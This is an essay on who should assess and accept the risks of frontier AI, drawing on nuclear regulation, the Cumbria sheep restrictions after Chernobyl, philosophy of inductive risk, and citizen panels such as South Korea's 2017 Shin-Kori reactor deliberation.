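| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US Commerce Department | What companies agree to give | Not under its voluntary agreements |
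| EU AI Office | The European Commission, of which it is part | Can demand documents and access, including to source code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain commissioned it; about 30 countries and several international bodies nominate advisers | Relies mainly on published research | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts recommended by the Secretary-General | No right of access | No |

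The British and American institutes employ people who can test models themselves and draw on secret intelligence about attackers, but a company that dislikes the terms can decline to take part. The two international panels have members from many countries, so no single government or company controls their conclusions. However, they review evidence and have no role in approving particular models. The UN panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

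The EU comes closest to the classic division of labour between scientists and public authorities. A panel of independent scientists, chosen by the Commission, can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. The AI Office can then investigate, and the Commission decides what to do. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission might not step in until people are already using it.

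American states have also begun to legislate, and Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. Compulsory audits would close the gap that voluntary ones leave, but an audit is not permission to release, and the auditor would still need the state to set a limit.

### What a survey of experts found

AI policy experts seem to want governments involved but not in sole charge. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the OECD and its research partners asked experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

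| Question | Answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| | Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Who should provide input? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
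| | AI companies | 1.12 |
| | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |
| Who should verify whether a system exceeds them? | Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
| | State actors | 0.89 |
| | AI companies | 0.79 |

Of all 98 statements, the experts disagreed most with letting companies set thresholds alone. They also disagreed, though much more mildly, with letting governments set them alone. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. This departs from the 1983 model, in which an accountable official makes the final decision. If a panel sets a limit that turns out to be far too lax, it is less clear whom the public can remove from office.

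The experts rated each verification option separately, so they could support several at once. They rated accredited third parties above the state, but a government could still do the accrediting. They also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). Private-sector respondents agreed less than others that a company should tell an independent public body when it crosses a capability threshold (averages of 0.50 and 1.33).

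The sample limits what these averages can show. The OECD invited 268 people from its own expert network and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379, 166 took part and 116 finished, and between 114 and 128 answered each item in the table. Academia, government, business and civil society each made up between a fifth and a quarter of those who gave their sector. But about 61% of those who gave their country lived in the United States, Britain or France, and nearly two-thirds were men. People who advise an intergovernmental body may also be unusually inclined to favour involving many groups in decisions. The survey included no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues admit that it may have given the impression that they were.

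### Weak capacity, capture and political pressure

Public authorities may lack the people and equipment to assess frontier AI risks, especially as AI companies employ many of the leading safety researchers. Koessler and colleagues accept that checking companies' risk estimates would take regulators a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators might even have to produce their own estimates. A weak agency could end up approving whatever companies submit, which might be worse than having no agency because the public would think somebody had checked.

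The usual answer to a regulator's limited expertise is to make the company prove its case. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, reviews a safety case, a structured argument in which the operator sets out the hazards and shows how it has reduced them. Finding a flaw in such an argument is easier than writing the argument. Regulators can also make risk estimates harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors could each estimate one step in a biological attack, such as acquiring or releasing the agent, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. An agency would still need skilled staff, but fewer than the industry employs.

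Even an expert agency can be captured, meaning that it comes to see things as the industry does. Before two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Congressional investigators later found the agency's oversight badly deficient. AI regulators may be especially prone to capture, because AI companies hold most of the expertise and officials may well go on to work for them.

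However, the aftermath also shows what public authority can add. Congress could investigate both the company and the regulator and change the law. A 2020 act required the FAA to make manufacturers document certain failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the FAA issued guidance to carry this out in 2024. When a company captures an outside evaluator that it chose itself, nobody may have the power to do the same.

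Politicians can also interfere directly. A government may want its own companies to beat another country's, or its armed forces may want the model that its safety institute is testing. A newly elected government can also repeal existing rules. A US executive order of 2023 required companies to notify the government before training very large models and to report the results of safety tests. The next president rescinded it in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

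Defenders of public assessment can reply that elected governments are supposed to be able to change how much risk they accept. The ministers who judged the danger at Canvey Island were making this kind of political choice. But governments shouldn't be able to alter the scientific estimate to suit their choice. Fixed terms for scientists and a duty to publish their findings would help prevent this, and rules passed by a legislature are harder to undo than an executive order. In the United States in 2025, though, a new administration could change much of the system without passing a law.

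### People who live under another government

Even a capable and honest national authority has no obvious right to accept risks for foreigners. American nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. Most of these people live under the government that sets the limits. Koessler and colleagues think that an AI limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models globally. If the company in the invented case is in California and the city at risk is Lagos, the city's residents couldn't vote out the American official responsible, however conscientiously she weighed their deaths.

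The EU's powers only partly deal with this. The Commission can keep an American model off the European market, but it can't stop the same model from being released elsewhere and used to attack Europeans. The Commission also isn't accountable to people outside the EU, such as those in Lagos.

Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards and inspects facilities, and each country adapts the standards to its own conditions. But as Behrens and Özcan note, many of the standards are not legally binding. The experts in the OECD survey also wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14). The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report could supply a shared estimate of the risks, so that countries would at least be arguing from the same evidence. Agreeing on how much risk to accept is harder. American and French nuclear limits,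 for example, differ tenfold. With AI, a model allowed in a laxer country could still harm people in a stricter one.

A national regulator has no mandate from people in other countries, but a company in California has no mandate from people in Lagos either, and it has a financial interest in releasing its model that the regulator lacks. So the regulator's lack of authority abroad is a poor reason to leave the decision with companies. But it does mean that the regulator's approval, however careful, can't settle the matter for everyone the model puts at risk.

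## The case that risk assessment is always partly political

Leaving the estimate to scientists and the decision to officials makes sense only if scientists can make the estimate without anybody's values affecting it. Many sociologists and some philosophers think they can't. The sociologists mostly hold some version of constructivism about risk, the view that what counts as a risk, and how large it seems, depends partly on social values and institutions. If they are right, the estimate itself is partly political, whether the scientists work for a company, a ministry or the United Nations.

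People on both sides tend to treat four claims as one: that groups worry about the dangers that suit their way of life; that ordinary people consider more than deaths when they judge how big a risk is; that institutions build assumptions about society into technical advice; and that nobody can accept a scientific hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest, and some have much better evidence than others.

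### Dangers that suit a way of life

*Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, argues that no society can worry about every danger, so each one picks dangers that help to hold it together. One example is the Lele, whom Douglas had studied in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Lele suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and pneumonia, but in this account they worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they blamed on wrongdoers, often powerful ones.

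Douglas and Wildavsky thought modern Americans do much the same. Members of an environmental group that distrusts big business have reason to dwell on pollution and nuclear power, because these dangers confirm what they already believe, while people who prize free markets have reason to play them down. Researchers later developed the idea into cultural theory, which sorts people into egalitarians, individualists, hierarchists and fatalists and predicts what each group will fear.

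The predictions did poorly in surveys. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that people's scores on the cultural scales explained only around 5 to 10% of the variance in their ratings of risk. Even 10% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3, so knowing that someone is an egalitarian would only slightly improve a guess about their fear of nuclear power.

A defender of the theory can reply that a survey inside one society misses whatever everyone there shares. If all the Lele fear lightning, differences among the Lele can't explain the fear. That is fair, but it also makes the theory hard to test. Even a correct explanation of why a group noticed a danger doesn't show whether the danger is real. Lead in petrol does harm children, and campaigners who disliked oil companies may have been quicker to believe it. The theory still supports the modest claim that somebody chooses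 which dangers the assessors look at, and that a different group might have chosen others.

### Counting more than deaths

In psychometric studies of risk perception, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards for overall risk and for particular qualities, such as whether those exposed can control the danger. In a comparison from the late 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students each ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year.

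The lay people ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk even though they thought it caused few deaths in an ordinary year. Their ratings rose with two sets of qualities, and nuclear power scored high on both. Slovic called the first set dread, which covers dangers that people feel they can't control, that could kill many at once or that fall unfairly on some. The second covers dangers that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

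*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) points out that multiplying probability by magnitude to get an expected number of deaths assumes that society doesn't care whether harm comes in rare disasters or frequent small accidents. Suppose that one technology kills one person a week, and another kills 5,200 people in a single accident once a century. Both kill 52 people a year on average, but a town can mind the second more without having miscalculated. HSE also draws this distinction by setting a separate limit for large accidents.

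The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts much less trust in public fear. He argues that when people can vividly imagine a disaster, they often ignore how unlikely it is. After the attacks of September 2001, for instance, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying, although driving was more dangerous. An official who had acted on this fear would have made things worse. Sunstein wants experts to correct such errors, and thinks a democratic government should respond to what its citizens value without adopting their factual mistakes.

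Sunstein is right that the psychometric studies don't show that the public judges probability well. Some dread probably rests on false beliefs about how often reactors melt down. Sjöberg also noted that the patterns in these studies come from averaging many people's ratings, and that qualities such as dread explain any one person's ratings much less well. But Sunstein himself distinguishes errors from values, and much of what Slovic found could reflect values. One way to tell them apart is to correct people's factual beliefs and see whether they still object. A nervous traveller who returns to flying after learning the accident rates had made an error. If residents learn that an accident at a planned reactor is very unlikely and still object because another city will get the electricity, their objection is about values, and better statistics won't resolve it.

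### Three weeks in Cumbria

Thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and other British uplands. Officials assured the public that there was no danger to health. Then, on 13 May, the agriculture ministry found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram, 50% above the limit of 1,000 (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks. Together with restrictions in Scotland and Northern Ireland, the ban covered more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the UK's total.

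The three weeks had some reasoning behind them. A lamb gets rid of about half its caesium every 12 days, so one that started at 1,500 would be below the limit in about a week. After three weeks it would contain:

1,500 × 0.5^(21/12) ≈ 450 becquerels per kilogram

This works only if the lamb stops eating caesium. Government scientists thought it would, because research on lowland clay had shown that caesium binds to the soil and stays out of new grass. But the fells are mostly acid peat, where caesium remains free to move. Roots took it up, lambs ate the grass, and their caesium levels stayed high. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

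The sociologist Brian Wynne described what happened next in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, drawing on long interviews with the farmers. The scientists still expected caesium levels to fall soon and advised farmers to hold on to their lambs. Some farmers who waited lost their compensation because they hadn't sold within the set period. Those who sold contaminated sheep, which officials had marked with paint, got very low prices. Lowland farmers bought these sheep, kept them on cleaner land until the caesium had gone, and made a large profit.

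Officials also suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farmers knew that valley grass is scarce and that the breeding flock depends on it. One said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". In another case, scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would bind the caesium when spread on the ground. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored them and later quietly gave up for that reason. *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* (Beresford, Lamb and colleagues, 1989) is a published study of treated pasture, so at least one bentonite trial did produce results.

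Many farmers also doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl. The worst contamination was close to Sellafield, a nuclear site where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactivity over much the same hills, and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. Scientists answered that they could identify the source from the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The farmers asked for measurements taken on the high fells before 1986, but the ministry sent them figures for other places or later dates. Nisbet confirms that nobody had taken measurements in the nearby uplands. It later emerged that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

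Farmers could also see how uncertain the measurements were. One told Wynne that 13 or 14 of his sheep had failed the test, and that the man with the counter tested them again and got the number down to three.

Even after the three-week forecast had failed, officials played down warnings that the problem would last. When a landowners' group said it thought restrictions might continue for 30 years, a junior agriculture minister replied that she saw "no evidence to justify" this, though she added that her officials were avoiding premature predictions (Hansard, 1988). In 2007, nine Cumbrian farms with 11,500 sheep still could not sell them freely (grough, *Chernobyl lamb ban still in force 21 years on*). The government lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after they began.

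The restrictions on selling sheep ended after officials changed how they measured the risk. The Food Standards Agency estimated how much radiation a person who ate a lot of this lamb would receive, instead of checking whether each sheep was above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. The estimate was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a limit of 1 for members of the public. Nisbet thinks the old limit was right for the emergency but that officials then kept it for years without questioning it. After the change, a lamb just above the old limit could be sold, although the same lamb would have been barred before.

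### What the farmers' case proves

Part of the failure was scientific error, which more science corrected. In The Independent's *Chernobyl's risk to sheep may persist for 15 years*, a researcher named Smith says that scientists in 1986 didn't have the knowledge they gained later. But some ecologists told Wynne that they had known how caesium would behave and had warned the government, and that thinking taken from physics dominated the official advice. They said so only afterwards, and Wynne calls the matter extremely complex. If they were right, the failure had as much to do with whom officials listened to as with what anybody knew.

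Wynne's main claim is about the assumptions behind the official advice, and it doesn't depend on the soil. The advice assumed that farms in the same valley were much alike, that a farmer could easily wait to sell and that the public needed to hear certainty. These assumptions all affected what the ministry told people to do, though none was a finding about caesium. On his account, the farmers also had good reason to judge the scientists by how the authorities had treated farmers before. They were used to weather and markets they couldn't control, and might have coped better with being told "we don't know".

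Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, makes a broader version of this argument. She uses the term co-production to describe how people settle what they know about the world and how they will organise it at the same time, with each affecting the other. For instance, American regulators concentrated on whether a genetically modified crop differed as a product from an ordinary one, while European regulators treated modification itself as a reason for extra scrutiny. The two approaches called for different studies, whose results could then make each approach look like common sense. In Cumbria, the limit of 1,000 becquerels led to years of testing and a market with two prices for sheep. The testing produced very good evidence about whether sheep met the limit, but much less about whether the limit was still right.

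Realists about risk object that none of this makes the danger itself a social product. The American sociologist Eugene Rosa defined risk as a situation in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. He argued that such situations exist whether or not anybody notices them, though our knowledge of them may be poor. This seems right. Caesium stayed in the peat whatever the ministry believed, and if its danger had been a matter of opinion, the three-week forecast couldn't have been wrong. But Rosa's definition also partly supports the constructivists, because people have to decide what is of value. A ministry that thinks only of consumers' health will describe the risk in Cumbria differently from one that also wants hill farming to survive.

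The case is easy to overinterpret. Wynne's evidence is mainly what farmers in one area told his team, and he accepts that some of them probably expected more of science than it could deliver in an emergency. Official testing protected the people who ate the lamb. In 1989 inspectors tested more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses and found none above the limit. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, found it "hardly surprising" that local people in studies like Wynne's struggled with the science and distrusted experts.

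Collins and Evans make a more useful criticism in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, where they treat the case as one about expertise. They argue that their approach sometimes calls for more public involvement and sometimes for less. The farmers spotted the trouble with the fences because they had worked with sheep all their lives. A shopper in Manchester wouldn't have spotted it, so the case is a good reason to consult people with relevant knowledge, with or without a degree, and a weaker reason to consult everybody.

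### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values enter science even when nobody is careless or biased. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

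A small calculation shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that an inspector has to decide whether to stop the sale of a flock that may be dangerous to eat. Let *p* be the probability that it really is dangerous. Stopping safe meat, a false alarm, costs 1 unit, and letting dangerous meat through costs *k* units. The expected costs are:

Selling the meat: *p* × *k*

Stopping the sale: (1 − *p*) × 1

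The inspector should stop the sale when the first figure is larger than the second, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). If she thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she should act above 1%. A colleague who gives more weight to ruined farmers may put the ratio at 9, and he should act only above 10%. Now suppose that both accept evidence that puts the probability at 5%:

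| A missed danger is worse by | Act above | Cost of selling | Cost of stopping | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | 4.95 | 0.95 | Stop the sale |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Allow the sale |

Two assessors can reach opposite verdicts on whether sheep meat is safe, using the same evidence and making no scientific mistakes, because they weigh the risk of ruining farmers against the risk of making customers sick differently. If the public hears only one of them say that the meat "is safe" or "is not safe", it will mistake that judgement for a scientific finding.

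The obvious reply is that the inspectors should just report the 5%. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) makes this reply using the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe is bound to serve one of them badly. Jeffrey argued that she should instead give both the same probability that it is safe and let each decide. He thought that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all.

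Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, which again means deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that it was not a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis or any other, but he admitted that the objection was weighty. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, and that physics textbooks state laws without saying how probable they are.

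Rudner's objection is stronger than it may sound, because scientists make many judgements before they reach a probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Wrongly classifying a borderline slide as cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, while wrongly classifying it as healthy may help leave a poison too loosely regulated. These judgements affect the tumour counts that statisticians then use to calculate a probability.

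Advisers face a similar choice when they report their results. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to present their results. Suppose that a ministry wants every risk labelled "low" or "high", with the line at 5%, and the evidence supports anything from 3% to 8%. It is hard to see how an adviser could pick a label without considering which mistake would be worse.

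Bruce Wavell objected that Rudner's argument covers only applied science, not hypotheses that scientists accept purely to advance knowledge. He may be right, but the argument would still cover risk assessment, which is applied by definition.

Jeffrey's reply is therefore useful as advice, even though it fails to remove values from science entirely. An inspector who reports "5%, or perhaps 3 to 8%" still makes some judgements about error, but she leaves the largest one to whoever is accountable for the decision.

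### Value-laden, but not arbitrary

Only two of the four claims challenge the separation between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. A group chooses which dangers to study before it makes any estimate, and officials can take dread and unfairness into account afterwards, when they decide whether a risk is tolerable. But assumptions about how people live, and judgements about which errors matter most, can affect the estimate itself. Both of these claims hold up fairly well, though people have to find out case by case, including for AI, how often such assumptions and judgements make a large difference.

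Neither claim means that one estimate is as good as another. The two meat inspectors disagree only when the probability of danger is between 1% and 10%. Both would allow the sale at 0.5% and stop it at 20%. If better measurements moved the estimate from 5% to 0.5%, they would agree without changing their values. An outsider who knows their ratios can also check whether they apply them consistently. Neither claim justifies an inspector using 99 for most farms and 9 for her brother's.

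Value judgements needn't be partisan. Two people who vote for the same party can disagree about how many false alarms are worth one missed danger. But nobody should treat a preferred outcome as evidence. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas argues that good science involves values, but that scientists still may not believe something because they would like it to be true. On her view, the consequences of a mistake may affect how much evidence a scientist demands. The fact that science involves values doesn't excuse an official who reports a 5% risk as 0.5% to protect the nuclear industry.

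Rudner thought that scientists could be more objective if they were precise about their value judgements. The same goes for their factual assumptions. In June 1986 the ministry could have said it expected the restrictions to last three weeks if caesium behaved in peat as it does in clay, and if farmers had enough valley grass to wait. A soil chemist could then have challenged the assumption about peat, and any hill farmer the one about grass.

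## The case for giving the public a part in judging risk

The hill farmers of Cumbria could have improved the ministry's advice, because they knew how sheep and grass behave on the fells. They also had a claim to be heard regardless of their expertise, because their livelihoods were at stake. And the farmers might have trusted the restrictions more if officials had worked with them from the start. Daniel Fiorino, a political scientist who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, set out general versions of these three arguments in 1990 and called them substantive, normative and instrumental.

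### A right, a source of knowledge and a way to make decisions last

The normative argument is that people should have a say in what endangers them, even if they tell the experts nothing new. On this view, leaving them out of a decision can wrong them even if the decision is good.

The substantive argument is that people know things experts miss. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, gives an example from Denver. Local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents, and city planners assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and often ran the only place in the neighbourhood to cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents agreed to set up new credit institutions instead.

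The instrumental argument is that decisions are more likely to last when the people they affect help make them, because fewer people will sue, protest or ignore the rules.

These arguments can lead to different choices about whom to include. An agency that cared only about knowledge could interview just twenty farmers, while one that cared only about acceptance would invite whoever could obstruct its plans. To respect people's rights, it would also have to include those with no special knowledge and no power to cause trouble. The instrumental argument, that participation helps win acceptance, is the easiest to abuse, since an agency that only wants people to feel heard may find that hospitality and a sympathetic chairman are enough. That would increase its perceived legitimacy without giving it any better claim to decide.

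### Alternating analysis and deliberation

In the US National Research Council's 1983 model, scientists finished their estimate of a risk before officials weighed it. A later committee of the council thought that summing up a risk involves value judgements, and that affected citizens may have essential information even if they lack technical training. Its report, *Understanding Risk* (1996), therefore proposed that analysis, meaning systematic work by specialists, should alternate with deliberation, in which officials, specialists and affected people discuss what to find out and what the findings mean.

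The process starts from the decision somebody has to make. In Cumbria, farmers and officials could have agreed on what they needed to know, such as whether lambs would be fit to sell before the valley grass ran out. Scientists would then have measured caesium in peat as well as clay. The farmers could have asked for new measurements on the high fells after seeing the results, and the process could have continued until both sides knew enough to choose a policy.

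Not everyone has to take part in everything. Renn and Schweizer (2008), in *Inclusive Risk Governance*, want to involve those who can contribute the knowledge and values that a decision needs. Applied to the five steps of a frontier AI risk assessment, this would give roughly the following division:

| Step | Public input it can use |
|---|---|
| Choosing which harms to examine | Anyone who might suffer can name harms and say which matter most |
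| Mapping how a harm could happen | People with practical experience, such as staff at small firms that criminals attack, can correct false assumptions |
| Testing the model | Users can report failures and volunteers can take part in studies, but specialists have to design the tests |
| Estimating probability and severity | Outsiders can question assumptions and say in advance which errors would be worse, but specialists make the estimate |
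| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | A cross-section of the public can weigh benefits and fairness, and help to set the limit |

The fourth step needs care. A panel of residents could decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, but it should not vote on the probability of an attack. The two meat inspectors in the previous section disagreed about whether a missed danger was 99 times or 9 times as bad, and residents could choose between those figures without knowing any chemistry. They should choose before anyone tests a flock, because otherwise they may pick whichever figure gives the verdict they want.

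All this takes time and money. In its report, the National Academies committee accepted that there were "legitimate concerns" about whether its approach was practical. It proposed matching the process to the situation, so that minor decisions don't get a large inquiry. There was also little evidence in 1996 that the approach worked. The committee admitted that many of its own examples had never been carefully evaluated, and that there was no clear definition of success to judge them by.

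### Being heard and having power

"Participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to running the programme. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods, and she sorted what she had seen into a ladder of eight rungs:

| Rungs, from the bottom | What people get |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Officials use the meeting to win support or to "cure" those who attend |
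| Informing, consultation, placation | People hear, speak or advise, but officials keep the right to decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | People share the decision, dominate it or run the programme themselves |

She called the middle group tokenism. At a meeting in Providence, black residents noticed that the city planned four playgrounds for the white district and only two for theirs. An official replied with a long technical explanation about costs per square foot, and the residents gave in and endorsed the plan. In Philadelphia, by contrast, a residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners. City staff had to settle any differences with the residents before submitting a plan to the council, which kept the final veto. Only about fifteen of the first 75 cities in the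 programme shared much power, and in all but one of those the residents had forced the city to negotiate.

Arnstein knew that her ladder was a simplification, and thought there might be 150 rungs in practice. A bigger problem for technical decisions is that the ladder measures only power. It would place an ill-informed committee with a majority of the votes above a well-informed one that only advises. Rowe and Frewer's *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* instead classifies public engagement exercises by the flow of information. Information goes from the organiser to the public in communication, from the public to the organiser in consultation, and both ways in participation. An exercise can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so it helps to ask both who learned something and who decided.

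### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The aim is to get informed opinions from people who are reasonably typical of the population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept to fill 30 to 200 places, adjusted so that the panel matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and social class.

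Suppose that graduates make up 40% of a country but 60% of the 1,000 people who volunteer for a panel of 100. The organisers reserve 40 places for graduates and 60 for everyone else:

Chance for a graduate volunteer: 40 ÷ 600, or about 1 in 15

Chance for any other volunteer: 60 ÷ 400, or about 1 in 7

This gives the right number of graduates, but it can't correct for traits the organisers didn't measure. If people who trust the government are more likely to volunteer, the panel will probably be too trusting, even if it matches the census.

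The members then spend from a day to several months learning about the subject and questioning specialists and interested groups. They discuss it both in small groups, usually with a neutral facilitator, and all together. At the end they make recommendations, which governments are usually free to reject, though some promise to give reasons if they do. A large citizens' assembly might have about 100 members and meet for 20 days, while a small citizens' council might have 15 members and finish in a weekend.

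Panel members tend to agree in the end. In one study cited by Kyi and colleagues, three-quarters of the proposals had more than 90% support. Good arguments may have persuaded people, or the panels may have kept to proposals nobody minded. Organisers also often forward only proposals with at least 75% support. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a panel got something right.

### Can 100 people decide for everyone else?

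The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that citizens chosen by lot can represent the rest, and could even make laws. Elections favour people who are rich, ambitious or well known, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance to serve. She also thinks that a varied group often solves problems better than a group of very able people who think alike. In her view, the assembly's authority would also depend on the public approving the system, for example in a referendum, and on the assembly staying open to ideas from outside.

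Cristina Lafont replies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that such an assembly would require everyone else to defer blindly. Its members are supposed to change their minds as they learn, and once they do, they no longer think like the people they were chosen to resemble. A woman who opposes a new reactor, for example, might hear that a panel has approved it by 60 votes to 40. She didn't choose the members and can't remove them. She also doesn't know whether the members who share her values voted for the reactor or against it, so if she has to accept the result, she is deferring blindly to strangers.

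Landemore's supporters can say that people already defer to parliaments, courts and juries, usually without reading the arguments. But voters can pick a party whose aims they share and vote against it next time, and a jury decides only one case, under laws that others made. The lottery gives everyone an equal chance of serving, but that chance is tiny. If South Korea, with about 42 million voters, filled 500 places a hundred times a year, the average voter would serve once in 840 years, so nearly everyone would be in the position of the woman who opposes the reactor.

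Lafont seems right about panels whose decisions bind everybody. Her objection is much weaker against panels that advise, and she supports using mini-publics to challenge officials or to start a wider debate. If a panel publishes its reasons, the woman can read them, and if they change her mind, she isn't deferring blindly. The hard cases are panels that have no legal power but whose advice a government has promised in advance to follow.

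### South Korea asks 471 people about two reactors

Moon Jae-in promised in his 2017 presidential campaign to stop building Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two nuclear reactors in Ulsan. But according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), the project was 28.8% complete when he took office and had cost about $1.4 billion. Almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the site. Moon said he would leave the decision to a panel of citizens and accept it unconditionally. Work stopped for three months, which the state nuclear company expected to cost another $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

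A committee of nine ran the process, and both sides of the dispute could object to candidates for the committee. The committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and drew 500 from the several thousand willing to take part, balancing them by sex, age and existing view of the reactors. Of these, 471 stayed to the end. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, describes the month that followed. Participants received a 70-page book in which each side made its case, and half the copies, chosen at random, put the opponents' chapters in the reverse order. Nuclear experts checked the figures but not the other arguments. There were eleven online lectures, and then everyone met for three days in October.

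Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that participants favoured finishing the reactors by 59.5% to 40.5%, or about 280 people to 191. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so chance in who was selected is unlikely to explain the majority. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) reported in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* that about 130 participants were undecided before the three-day meeting and about 13 afterwards.

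The participants rated safety the most important consideration, and 53.2% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear energy in the long run, while 9.7% wanted it to rely more. Many also asked for stricter safety measures, more investment in renewable energy or a plan for spent fuel. Deliberation does not always lead to support for finishing reactors. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean panel with a similar one in Japan in 2012, after which support for abolishing nuclear power had risen significantly.

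Moon accepted the result two days later. Construction resumed, but he kept his policy of building no further reactors until a later president reversed it in 2022. Some anti-nuclear groups were unhappy, but many said they would respect the outcome. The committee had published its minutes, and television had broadcast debates between academics, so people outside the panel could follow the arguments. This partly answers Lafont's objection.

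Critics attacked the process from both sides. Huang, Chen and Park (2021), in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, interviewed activists and others involved and concluded that the government had kept control of the decisions that mattered. It asked only about these two reactors, not whether to use nuclear energy at all, and set a three-month limit to suit a ministry's planning timetable. It also refused anti-nuclear groups' request to give extra weight to young people and people living near nuclear plants. In a strictly proportional panel, the 4 million people within 30 kilometres would get about 37 of the 471 places, although an accident would hurt them most. Other commentators complained that stopping work on the reactors before the panel met had put pressure on it to cancel them.

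Huang and colleagues are convincing about the agenda, but the panel told the president to break a campaign promise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was just a tool of the ruling party. He may not have minded much, since the panel gave him a respectable way to drop an expensive promise and a majority for his long-term policy.

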